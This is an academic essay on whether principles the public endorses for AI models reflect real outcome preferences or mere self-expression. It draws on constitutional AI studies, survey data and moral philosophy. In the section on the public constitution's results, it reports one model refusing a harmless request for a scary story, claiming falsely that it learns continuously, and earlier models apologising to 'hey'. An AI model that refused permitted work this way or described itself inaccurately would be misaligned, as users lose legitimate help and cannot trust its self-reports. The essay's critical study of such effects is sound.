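Some legal scholars would say that one purpose of a constitution is to declare an identity. Albert (2015) argues that even the rules for amending a constitution express values. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would weaken its guarantee of human dignity. *Integration referendums as expressions of constituent power*, a case study of Ireland, argues that even routine constitutional referendums let people show their political unity. According to *Measuring and Manipulating Constitutional Evaluations in the States*, Americans revere their national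 constitution because of its link to the country's founding myth, and judge their state constitutions by different standards. Such expression can also be useful, because people who see themselves in a constitution may be more willing to obey and defend it.

This reply only partly carries over to AI. A national constitution works only if citizens, officials and judges go along with it, so their loyalty matters. A chatbot follows its principles, to the extent that it does, because of its training. Public approval might make people trust the chatbot more, but symbolic wording is riskier in its principles than in a national constitution. Albert, Barak-Corren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Which Constitutional Provisions Are Most Important?* that some provisions of national constitutions probably affect how governments function, while others are largely symbolic. A judge can usually tell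 a sentence about the flag from one about term limits, but in constitutional AI any principle, even a symbolic one, can decide which of two answers the model learns to give.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and geography. They took only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense.

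Participants saw short statements, such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive", and chose to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more. Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, meaningless, irrelevant or impossible to put into practice, which left 275. People cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each, so the average remaining statement received at most about 140. A single vote was therefore far more likely to decide whether a statement was accepted than a vote in a national election is to decide the result, though it could affect only one principle among dozens.

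An algorithm then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues gave each statement the score

*score* = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Multiplying the two shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% agreement in both groups, or with 95% in one and about 76% in the other. The researchers chose that number so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, and had no independent reason for it.

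Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles, and about half of their content overlapped with the 58 that Anthropic's staff had written. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and access for disabled people. They also more often described what an AI should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what it should avoid.

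### From "respectful" to "most respectful"

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. It was also more likely to answer contested factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows that it wasn't, while the other model answered that it had no view.

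Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's principles scored 22 Elo points higher, which means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely significant, while an earlier account, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference.

None of these tests measured how closely a model followed its constitution, or whether the voters would have liked the result. Some of the examples suggest they might not have. Someone who agrees that an AI should be respectful is probably asking for a minimum, but a rule to choose the "most respectful" answer favours the more respectful of any two, even if the difference is tiny and that answer is worse in other ways.

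One of the public's principles is "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. Few people who say a chatbot shouldn't be scary are thinking of a user who asks for a scary story. Another principle favours answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was designed to learn continuously and got smarter with more data. The other model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge was fixed during training. The public constitution also calls for answers that are "as truthful as possible", but it has no rule for what to do when principles conflict.

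The researchers chose these examples to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often such things happen. Principles written by a company can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic reports that early versions of both models might respond to "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The training had rewarded harmlessness too heavily, and the researchers had to reduce that reward.

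### What the scoring left out

Participants agreed with most of the statements they read, and the median statement scored 0.70. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides", but their scoring also favours statements that are easy to endorse.

Three of the 21 statements the researchers supplied specify what the AI should give up. One would have it protect free speech even when the content may be harmful. Another would put the common good above individual rights, and a third would put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution includes none of these three, but it does include all the supplied statements against torture, racism and threats.

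This doesn't show that anyone voted expressively, because people can sincerely disagree about liberty and sincerely oppose torture. But it does mean the process mostly kept statements on which an expressive vote looks the same as a vote meant to affect the outcome.

The researchers told participants that their votes would lead to rules for training a chatbot, which may have encouraged them to take the questions seriously. But participants didn't see how a chatbot would behave under any of the rules. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of this behavior in future, and letting them discuss the principles with one another.

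### Ranking answers instead of principles

OpenAI has tried something closer to this. It publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Instead of voting on the Spec, they each read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

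OpenAI also had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and especially often on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the model may have relied on what people tend to like.

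Ranking answers should leave less room for expression than approving principles, because participants can see what they are endorsing. But they don't have to rely on the answer they rank first, so some rankings may still be expressive. The disagreements arose on subjects on which people tend to take sides. We would expect this if some rankings were expressive, but also if people sincerely disagreed. Participants also judged each case in isolation, so someone could approve of a chatbot writing erotica, for example, without having to think about children who might use it.

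OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI's participants had judged answers, but the company didn't show them the proposed changes or ask whether they agreed with them. Anthropic's participants had approved sentences without seeing how a model would apply them.

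### Two people who want the truth

Both companies gave people something to react to. The PRISM survey had participants rate chatbot answers, but it also asked them to describe in their own words how an AI should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted 1,500 of these descriptions by the values they mentioned. The table shows how many people mentioned each of several values.

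| Value | Asked for it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safety guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

About 49% of people asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. The smaller numbers are rough, because two people who coded the same descriptions agreed only moderately. The descriptions also averaged only about 40 words, and people may have left out things they took for granted.

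Most of those who asked for truth used a word like "factual" or "accurate" without explaining it. Among those who did explain, some wanted the AI to rely on experts and reputable sources, some wanted it to present all sides so that they could make up their own minds, and some wanted it to tell unpopular truths that they thought political correctness was suppressing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these ideas of truth "potentially incompatible". They would conflict on some questions, though rarely on ones like the boiling point of water.

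Suppose Anna and Peter both write that an AI should always be truthful. A father then asks a chatbot whether the measles vaccine causes autism. The chatbot could answer that large studies have found no link. Or it could describe the same studies, give equal space to people who believe in a link, and leave the father to decide. Anna prefers the first answer, because equal space would mislead the father about the evidence. Peter prefers the second, because he thinks a chatbot that leaves out a widely held view is hiding something. Each could say that the other's preferred answer breaks the rule they both wrote.

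Suppose that half the public thinks like Anna and half like Peter, and that both opinion groups in Anthropic's exercise are split the same way. "The AI should be truthful" would get 100% agreement in each group and score 1. "The AI should not give equal space to claims that nearly all experts reject" would get 50% in each and score 0.25, far below the cutoff. The constitution would include only the first statement, leaving the question that divides Anna and Peter to the model.

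Neither of them is being expressive, since each wants chatbots to answer in a particular way. But Joan might write the same sentence only because she enjoys thinking of herself as fair-minded. Her choice between two answers may then depend on which party each one helps, whereas Anna's should depend on the evidence.

People's behaviour in the survey doesn't show how many of them resemble Joan. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between participants and chatbots, and found errors in 9 of the 12 answers that made factual claims. Two participants picked the answer with the most mistakes, but they may not have noticed them. Another dismissed correct answers about the safety of Covid-19 vaccines as propaganda, but may have sincerely believed that the answers were false.

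### When a company writes the rules

Neither company gave the public control over the rules for its products. Anthropic used the public constitution to train an experimental model, and OpenAI decided for itself which changes to accept. Both companies write their products' rules in-house, including such recent examples as the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and the Model Spec that OpenAI reorganised in October 2026.

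These authors are in a similar position to the members of Brennan and Hamlin's small convention. Each has a real chance of deciding what a sentence says, and their employer has to deal with the complaints if the sentence works badly. The low-cost theory therefore predicts that they have less reason to write expressively than a member of the public has to vote expressively.

Rules for an AI also have outside readers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as an internal "north star" and as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. An author might include a sentence because she wants the model to follow it, wants outsiders to read it, or values saying it. Any of these motives could have played a part when OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented a revision as reinforcing the company's commitment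 to "intellectual freedom".

By Hamlin and Jennings's definition, a company that praises freedom in order to win customers isn't being expressive, because it wants an outcome, though not the one its statement describes. Such motives are probably a more common reason than expression to doubt that a company means the principles it states.

Crampton and Farrant's worry about small committees applies here too. Three of Anthropic's 58 original principles steer the model away from seeming to give medical, legal or financial advice. These principles may protect users from bad advice and may also protect the company from lawsuits. The researchers put a similar rule to the public in 2023, and it isn't among the public's 75 principles. We would expect this difference if the company wrote its principles to protect itself, but also if its staff knew more than the public about how such advice goes wrong.

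Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution mainly for its model, Claude, to read, and gives reasons for much of what it asks. In it, the company apologises to any of its models that it has already harmed by mistake. The apology may well be an expressive act, since people often apologise because they think they should, regardless of the result. But Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution, so it may have hoped that the apology would affect how Claude behaves. The apology could have that effect even if Anthropic had no such hope.

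OpenAI's October 2026 Spec has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These are as abstract as most of the principles the public chose. But while the 75 public principles all have equal weight, OpenAI makes faithfulness the foundation and limits it with firm boundaries that the company sets, so readers learn something about what should give way when values conflict.

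### Which principles invite expression?

No study described here has tested which features of a principle lead people to endorse it as a way to express who they are, so the suggestions below are inferences from the evidence on votes, surveys and public input.

The rules people endorse for an AI are likely to be abstract. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". Hardly anybody could object to these instructions or use them to predict what a chatbot would do. A person who agrees with such a principle has no particular outcome to aim at, so her agreement must come from something else. She could enjoy approving of goodness, but she could also be polite or in the habit of clicking "agree".

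People may also endorse a principle to express who they are if it doesn't mention a drawback. The researchers supplied the statement "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity," and it passed. Fewer participants might have agreed if it had added that the chatbot would refuse many questions about health, law and money. Those who still agreed would have given better evidence that they wanted a cautious chatbot.

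Mentioning a principle's downside won't always help, because some downsides make a principle more attractive to endorse. Some people in the descriptions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed asked for the truth even if it hurts, and others objected to protecting people's feelings. Someone who writes this may want blunt answers, or may enjoy being the sort of person who can take them. If she expects other people's feelings to suffer, that downside doesn't make endorsing the principle any worse for her. A downside that she would bear herself should be a better test.

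Group symbols are the third likely feature, since people can endorse a principle to show whose side they are on. One participant in Anthropic's exercise proposed that "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Many Americans associate DEI with one party, so they could have voted on this statement to show support for that party or opposition to it. The statement failed because too few people agreed with it. People can also attach partisan meaning to more neutral wording. Among participants in the PRISM survey who wanted an AI without bias, some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one. Both groups could vote for an unbiased AI to vote against the other side.

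Anthropic's scoring gives a low score to any statement that one group loves and the other hates, which offers some protection against divisive slogans. But it doesn't protect against symbolic statements that almost everyone likes. For example, the public constitution includes "Choose the response that is most friendly." This could have passed because people in both groups enjoy endorsing friendliness, even if many of them would want a blunt answer when they ask a chatbot whether their business plan will work.

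## Should an AI act on a value that was endorsed expressively?

Even if a developer knew that a principle passed only because people enjoyed endorsing it, they would still have to decide whether the AI system should follow it. Philosophers have rarely discussed this exact question, but they have long argued about which preferences a government should count and whether it is rational to do something because of what it means. Their arguments suggest that the system could set the principle aside, act on it as stated, or respect it in how it speaks and behaves without treating it as a goal.

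Suppose Ruth, a member of a hospital's board, agreed in a survey about rules for the hospital's AI adviser that it should "never put a price on a life". A year later, the board asks her to choose between two budgets that differ only in how they spend $1 million. Budget A pays for an operation for Daniel, a boy on the children's ward who will die without it. Budget B pays for infection control, which should prevent five deaths next year among patients nobody can yet identify. Ruth asks the adviser which budget to choose.

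Suppose we know why Ruth agreed with the rule and what she wants now, though nobody could be sure of either in practice. She agreed because she likes being someone who holds life sacred, and she gave no thought to how the adviser would apply the rule. Now that she has to choose, she wants above all for as few patients as possible to die.

Choices like this upset people. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people reacted with moral outrage when someone put a monetary value on something sacred. A passage quoted in *Tetlock the Prophet*, a blog post about the article, defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as too important to compare with ordinary ones. In one of the study's stories, a hospital administrator must decide whether to spend $1 million to save a child, and readers tended to disapprove of him whatever he decided.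 Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, describe how people can take offense at even being asked what their children or friendships are worth in money. Ruth might therefore object to the adviser's reasoning even if she agreed with its conclusion.

### Setting the endorsement aside

An AI system that tries to give people what they want needs evidence of what that is. Ruth would have agreed with the rule whether it saved patients or led to more deaths, so her agreement isn't evidence of which outcome she wants. In Bayesian terms, her answer was equally likely whatever she wanted, so it gives the system no reason to change its estimate of what she wants.

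Some utilitarians already leave certain preferences out of their calculations. In *Laundering preferences* (1995), a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Robert Goodin argues that they can do so and still hold that what people want is what matters. He mainly worries about nasty preferences, such as a sadist's. Societies usually guard against these by filtering the output. They count the sadist's wishes like everyone else's but use rights to forbid some results. Goodin would rather filter the input and leave the sadist's wishes out from the start, because merely counting a wish to humiliate someone disrespects her.

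He gives five grounds for doing this. People's choices can misrepresent what they want, for instance because they lacked information or wanted to avoid responsibility. They can also wish they had different preferences, as many smokers do. Their plans can imply a preference they don't admit to, as when a driver refuses to wear a seat belt but has plans that depend on staying alive. People may also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else does the same. The last ground comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that we take account of other people's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy can't oblige anyone to help a sadist cause suffering. Harsanyi would also exclude envy, resentment and malice.

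Ruth's endorsement isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't apply to it. Goodin's first ground fits better, because her answer misrepresents what she wants for the patients. But using his argument against expressive values takes it further than he does, and perhaps in a direction he would reject. Goodin thinks voters launder their own preferences. Because each vote has so little effect, they express their ethical preferences instead of their selfish ones, so for him the preferences they express this way may be the cleaner ones. As an example, he uses mid-century death rates to work out how much less a 40-year-old should value a benefit for each year she has to wait, given that she might die first. The answer is about 0.4% for an American and 2.15% for an Indian. Yet people vote for public projects that will barely begin to produce benefits before they die.

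If the adviser sets the rule aside, it can compare the budgets directly. Harsanyi's method for moral judgements is to imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Here those people are Daniel and the five future patients, so someone who didn't know which of the six she was would have a 1 in 6 chance of living under Budget A and a 5 in 6 chance under Budget B. The adviser therefore recommends B, as Ruth wants, and might add that B saves lives for $200,000 each while A costs $1 million to save one.

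But the adviser has put a price on a life in front of someone who asked it not to. Even if her endorsement didn't show which budget she wanted, it was some evidence of how she wanted the adviser to talk about patients. This approach also depends on knowing her motive. If she meant what she said, the adviser has ignored the only thing she told it on the subject. A company could abuse the same reasoning by deciding that any public principle it finds expensive must have been expressive.

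### Taking people at their word

Defenders of the second answer think that treating Ruth's endorsement as evidence is already a mistake. A person who says what she values commits herself to something, and other people respect her by taking her at her word. An AI system that decides she didn't mean it claims to know her values better than she does. It might make the same claim about millions of people without telling any of them. Goodin accepts that laundering preferences is paternalistic, but he thinks it is gentler because it relies on the person's own preferences and because it only ignores a demand, without forcing her to do anything. The defenders can reply that his first reason assumes what they dispute, since somebody else decides which of her preferences to rely on.

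Those who favor acting on expressive endorsements can also argue that ignoring these endorsements encourages more of them. People have less reason to think about what a rule would do if they know that an AI system will second-guess their endorsement instead of following it, so they can go on endorsing whatever makes them feel good.

A rigid rule may also be useful even if the people who endorsed it never considered its usefulness. Robert Nozick, in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, explains principles partly as devices for resisting temptation. Someone who resolves never to snack between meals makes each snack stand for all the snacks she might eat later, so eating one biscuit now seems as bad as eating hundreds. Principles also draw a line where there may be no other obvious place to stop. A hospital board that lets one patient die to save $1 million may find it hard to explain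 why it should spend $900,000 on the next. A rule against ever letting a patient die to save money is crude, but a board that is short of money would find it easier to justify exceptions to a subtler rule.

Taken literally, however, the rule doesn't tell Ruth which budget to choose. It seems to favour Budget A, because otherwise the board would be refusing to save Daniel because of cost. But the rule also stops the board from refusing infection control for the same reason, and the board can't afford both. The adviser could decline to answer, which would leave Ruth without help. Or it could choose Daniel because his life is most visibly at stake, but then four more people would die than under Budget B.

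Ruth's authority also has limits. If she were ill and refused an expensive treatment for herself, the hospital should respect her decision even if she had made it partly to show what kind of person she is. But filling in a survey doesn't give her authority over the lives of Daniel and the five future patients. If the adviser departs from the rule for their sake, it isn't being paternalistic towards her, because it isn't acting for her good.

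The case for following the rule is stronger when an organisation has promised to follow it. Tullock's town should probably collect the tax it voted for, even though nobody wanted it, because the voters were entitled to expect their vote to count. If the hospital had told its staff that the adviser would follow whatever rules they chose, the hospital would need their permission to drop one. Where there was no such promise, the adviser can avoid much of the disrespect by telling Ruth that Budget B departs from a rule she agreed to, explaining why it recommends B anyway, and letting her disagree. A developer who filters expressive answers out of training data can't easily do this, because the people who gave those answers will never see that they were removed.

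### Honouring it as expression

The third answer is to treat Ruth's endorsement as an expression of her attitude towards patients, and to respect that attitude. The adviser would choose between the budgets on other grounds, but it would be careful about how it talks about Daniel and what it puts in Ruth's name, and it would refuse to do some things.

Nozick gives a reason to think that expression matters. In ordinary decision theory, an act gets its value from the results it is likely to cause. Nozick thinks that it can also get value from what it stands for, which he calls symbolic utility. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed that a rational person should choose the act with the highest decision value, where

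decision value = *a* × causal utility + *b* × evidential utility + *c* × symbolic utility

Causal utility depends on what the act would bring about, and evidential utility depends on what the act indicates. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how much each kind of utility should count. In the voting formula, symbolic utility would be part of *E*, the value of the act. A vote for a charity can stand for being generous and take on some of the value the voter sees in generosity. Nozick points out that a 50% chance of reaching a goal needn't have half the goal's symbolic utility. This fits the voting formula, which multiplies *G*, but not *E*, by the pivot probability.

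One of Nozick's examples is the minimum wage, which he suggests people may support because it symbolises helping the poor. Economists disagree about whether it does help them. On Nozick's account, one sign that people support a policy for its symbolic value is that they keep supporting it despite strong evidence that it doesn't work. A reformer who simply abolished the policy would take away something they value, so she should offer another policy that symbolises the same goal and does less harm.

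He also mentions the case of a trapped miner. People will spend a fortune to rescue him, although the same money might have saved more lives if the mine had spent it on preventing accidents. Some writers have argued that the rescue's symbolic meaning should affect how we divide money between rescue and prevention. Daniel corresponds to the miner, and Budget B to accident prevention.

The main objection is that a symbol can be worth too much to people. Nozick admits that people may do something with terrible results because of what it means to them, and gives drug prohibition as an example. He has no general way to tell good symbolic meanings from bad ones, and the formula doesn't determine how large the weights should be. If *c* is large enough, the formula implies that Ruth should save Daniel and let the other five die. Nozick doesn't think that symbolic meanings must always give way to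 consequences. To anyone who thinks that results are the bottom line, he replies, "But why is this bottom line better than all other lines?" He would still have a rational person look for a symbol that is almost as satisfying without the terrible results.

Elizabeth Anderson's 1993 book *Value in Ethics and Economics* gives expression an even more central role. Anderson thinks we value people by having attitudes towards them, such as love, respect or concern, and that an act is rational if it adequately expresses attitudes that it makes sense to have. For example, a woman might visit her father knowing that his dementia will make him forget the visit within minutes. A paid companion might cheer him up more. If she cared only about his mood, she should send the companion, but she goes herself because she loves him and this is how she shows it. Results still matter in Anderson's theory, because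 someone who doesn't care whether her father has eaten isn't concerned about him.

On this view, two board members could both choose Budget B and still act differently. One might treat Daniel as an expense the hospital has avoided. The other might visit his parents, explain the decision and ask other hospitals for help.

Anderson's theory depends heavily on shared norms. She argues that a person can't honour someone with a gesture that no one recognises as an honour. This seems too strong, because people can care about something in ways that those around them don't understand. The norms may also be bad. *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), a review with the same title as the book, argues that her social account of rationality can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. An AI that learned what counts as respect from a community could learn its prejudices too.

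### What people do with their answers

Nozick and Anderson wrote about actions in general, but *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a 2025 draft paper in political science, applies a similar idea to survey answers. It treats a survey as an odd, one-sided conversation in which people can do more than report what they think. Following the philosopher J. L. Austin, it distinguishes between the answer itself, what the person is trying to do by giving it, and the effect it has. A non-voter who claims to have voted may be telling the researcher that she takes her civic duty seriously. Her answer is an error only if we assume that she was trying to report what she did.

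Some answers also help enforce a norm. People follow norms partly because they expect others to follow them, and they learn what to expect from what others say. In the draft's example of democratic norms, a respondent who excuses a politician for refusing to accept a fair election defeat also signals that such behaviour may be acceptable.

Ruth may have been doing something like this. If she agreed with the rule to discourage people from talking about patients as costs, she wanted an outcome after all, and the adviser can help bring it about by choosing its words carefully. The draft's account helps less with Joan's low mark for the accurate answer, because the mark encourages gloomy answers that do the same damage whether we call it an error or a meaningful political act.

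The third answer works fairly well for Ruth. The adviser recommends Budget B because it should save five people. It tells her plainly that Daniel will die without his operation, and suggests asking charities and other hospitals to pay for it. If she asks for a press statement, the adviser won't write that saving him wasn't worth $1 million. It doesn't volunteer a cost per life, but gives her the figures if she asks, because she may need them to defend her decision.

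Daniel's parents could fairly complain that this is the same budget described in kinder words. Goodin discusses a similar problem when he proposes that legislatures ban racist talk from their debates. Members could still vote for racist laws, so he concedes that the ban would be little more than a "polite fiction". He thinks the ban would still be worthwhile, because people gain or lose dignity mostly through symbols and gestures. But gestures may not be enough for Ruth. If the only way to show that Daniel's life is beyond price is to pay for his operation, the adviser must either act on the value or set it aside.

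A badly designed choice can create this kind of conflict. Under plurality rule, a voter who wants to show support for a small party may have to help elect the candidate she likes least. Wodak argues in *The Expressive Case Against Plurality Rule* that it is morally objectionable to force this dilemma on voters when preferential voting would avoid it, whichever system produces better results. By analogy, the hospital's survey was unfair to Ruth because she couldn't say that life is sacred without also endorsing a rule for the adviser. A better survey would have separated the two, but it wouldn't have provided the money for both budgets.

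### Rules that fit the job

Perhaps the adviser shouldn't be trying to satisfy Ruth's preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values, change them with context, and can't always weigh one value against another. They propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. The hospital's adviser would then do what a good budget adviser does, whichever board member it was working for, as a human finance officer would.

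If this proposal is right, Ruth's endorsement may contain information after all. A reward model puts everything on a single scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning rewards suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Someone who endorses "never put a price on a life" is declaring that she isn't willing to trade lives off against money. This could be a reason for the adviser to report deaths and costs separately instead of combining them into a score. The adviser then wouldn't have to guess why Ruth endorsed the rule.

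The stakeholders still have to agree on the standards, and they may endorse them expressively, as the public can when it votes on an AI constitution. For example, "A good adviser treats every life as priceless" would probably be popular. Negotiation should help if the stakeholders have a real budget to divide, because a doctor who insists that her own patients are priceless will have to explain to a colleague why his must go without. If they agree only that the adviser should present the facts, Ruth still won't get a recommendation.

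### What would she want if she knew more?

Another way to avoid choosing between the three answers is to ask what Ruth would want if she were better informed. Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in the right state of mind. He thought only true preferences should count. This approach would solve the problem if Ruth endorsed the rule because she mistakenly thought the hospital could afford to treat everyone, since learning the facts would change her mind.

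But an expressive endorsement needn't involve a mistake. Suppose we apply the formula for Joan's lead, *s* × *v* + *e*, to Ruth, who has some doubts about how the rule would work. She values the outcome at −4 (*v*) and the pleasure of endorsing the rule at +1 (*e*), and her own answer has a weight of 0.02 (*s*). Her lead is 0.92, and she agrees with the rule about 72% of the time. She then learns how many patients could be lost under the rule, and her *v* falls to −10. Her lead is now 0.8, and she still agrees 69% of the time. She dislikes the likely outcome more than twice as much as before, but her answer has hardly changed.

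Ruth's answer does change if we imagine that the decision is hers alone, though it didn't when we imagined her well informed. With *s* at 1, her lead is −9 and she almost never agrees. But *e* still affects her choice. A milder version of Ruth, with a *v* of −0.5, would have a lead of +0.5 as the sole decider, and would usually choose a rule whose results she didn't want. We would still face our original question of whether to call that her true preference or to subtract *e* first. Idealising her preferences can correct her mistakes, but it hides the disagreement over whether expression should count instead of resolving it.

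Nozick notes that some symbolic meanings stop mattering to us once we know where they came from, while others, like that of a romantic gesture, still matter. We could ask whether Ruth would stand by her endorsement if she realised that she had given it because it felt good and had no consequences for her. If the thought embarrassed her, the adviser could disregard the endorsement. If she still wanted to be someone who says such things, the adviser would have a reason to respect her attitude, but she wouldn't have told it whether patients should die for the sake of the rule.

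An imaginary, better-informed Ruth also can't complain if the adviser misjudges her. Goodin suggests that when politicians override what voters demand, the voters should be able to judge them afterwards. The hospital could likewise ask Ruth a year later whether she was glad of the advice. This is a weak check, because people often persuade themselves that they were right, but it at least gives the real Ruth a say.

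### If the money would buy hip replacements

The hospital case is easier than many real ones, because Ruth wanted fewer deaths and one budget would clearly lead to fewer. Suppose instead that Budget B would pay for 50 hip replacements. The choice is then between saving Daniel's life and relieving the pain of 50 people.

An adviser that has set the rule aside needs another way to compare the budgets. Using Harsanyi's method, Ruth would imagine having an equal chance of being any of the 51 patients. Budget B is better if 50 new hips are worth more than one life, so each hip must be worth more than 2% of a life. Someone who would accept at most a 2% risk of dying for a new hip would be indifferent between the budgets, and someone who would accept a greater risk would choose B. This method values Daniel's life in hips rather than dollars, which Ruth may find just as offensive.

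An adviser that follows the rule as stated will probably choose Daniel. It will then keep choosing patients whose lives the hospital could save until there is no money left for anyone who is in pain but not in danger of dying. Few people who endorse the rule would want to be treated in such a hospital.

The third answer is also less useful here. The adviser can still speak about Daniel with respect, but it can't rely on Ruth's wish for fewer deaths, because it can't infer from that wish how much pain she would accept to prevent one. Her closest thing to an answer is "Never put a price on a life", which she said without thinking about hips. The adviser should ask her again, this time about Daniel and the other 50 patients, rather than read her statement as a demand to save Daniel at any cost or as proof that she doesn't care.

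## How can elicitation separate expressive answers from outcome preferences?

The hospital can ask Ruth again, this time about Daniel and the 50 people waiting for new hips, but she may enjoy saying "save the boy" as much as she enjoyed saying that nobody should price a life. A better question has to affect one of her motives without affecting the other. The formula for a rater's lead is *s* × *v* + *e*. A researcher can raise *s* by making the answer matter more, or lower *e* by giving people another way to express themselves. Other methods charge people for strong answers, pay them for honest ones, or ask about particular cases instead of principles. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, so how well they would work on expressive answers about values is partly guesswork.

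### Carry out one of the answers

Economists can rarely afford to carry out every choice a subject makes in an experiment, so they often carry out only one, picked at random. As with consequential survey questions, a subject who cares only about results should then make each choice as if it were the only one.

This reasoning fails for people with expressive motives. Suppose Joan, with a *v* of −10 and an *e* of +1, rates 30 pairs of answers, and one of her picks will decide how her own chatbot answers for the next month. If she takes the odds at face value, *s* is 1/30, her lead is 0.67, and she still picks the gloomy answer 66% of the time. If she rates only two pairs, *s* is 1/2 and she picks it 2% of the time. A study of expression should therefore ask few questions and make each answer likely to decide the outcome.

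Giving people's answers a real consequence can change those answers substantially. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, had people vote on donating $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency. In one group the majority's decision was binding, so everyone either donated $4 or received it, and 44% voted to donate. In another group the vote changed nothing, and 76% voted to donate, even though the researchers had asked them to answer as if the money were real. The experiment was small, with 114 people in four groups, and it doesn't show whether the extra yes votes came from people who enjoyed looking generous or from people who hadn't thought about the $4.

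Researchers can attach personal consequences to people's answers about AI. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people's answers shaped an AI agent that then made choices for them, and those choices could determine their bonus. A company could likewise have raters use a chatbot that follows their own ratings.

This works best for values that affect only the person who holds them. Joan's chatbot would show what she wants to read, but she may want accurate figures for herself and gloomy ones for other voters. To learn what she wants for others, the researchers would have to let other people use her chatbot, which would be wrong if its answers could harm them. A hospital also shouldn't use a lottery to decide whether Ruth's answer about Daniel takes effect.

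### Let people state their loyalty first

The company could let Joan say what she thinks of the government before asking which answer she would want to rely on, much as a restaurant might let diners rate the food and the service separately. The best evidence for this is the study of dating profiles, in which Democrats' political bias halved when they could rate the person's politics separately.

If this outlet halved Joan's *e* too, the gloomy answer's lead when she is an ordinary rater would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and she would still pick it 57% of the time. Even if the outlet removed *e* completely, she would pick the gloomy answer 45% of the time, because she feels her rating hardly matters. The outlet takes away her reason to pick the gloomy answer but gives her little reason to pick the accurate one, so it should work better when her rating also has higher stakes.

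Ballots can also give people more room to express themselves. A voter who can mark only one option has to use that mark both to influence the result and to show where she stands. Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira (2023), in *The expressive power of voting rules*, define one rule as more expressive than another if it lets voters express everything the other does, and more. In May 2020 they asked 1,977 people in Britain to vote on how to reopen the country after the first Covid-19 lockdown. Votes counted only if people also answered extra questions, so voting took extra time.

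Of the people who could vote for only one policy, 2.3% could express their actual preference, compared with 72% of those who could rank the policies. The ranked ballot didn't raise turnout by itself. But among people who had read about other voting rules beforehand, turnout was 83% with the ranked ballot and 77% with the single vote. People may therefore benefit little from a better way to express their preferences unless they notice it.

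Voters in Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira's experiment get satisfaction from stating their actual preferences, while Joan enjoys endorsing an answer she wouldn't want to rely on. The experiment doesn't show that a fuller ballot makes people think more about outcomes.

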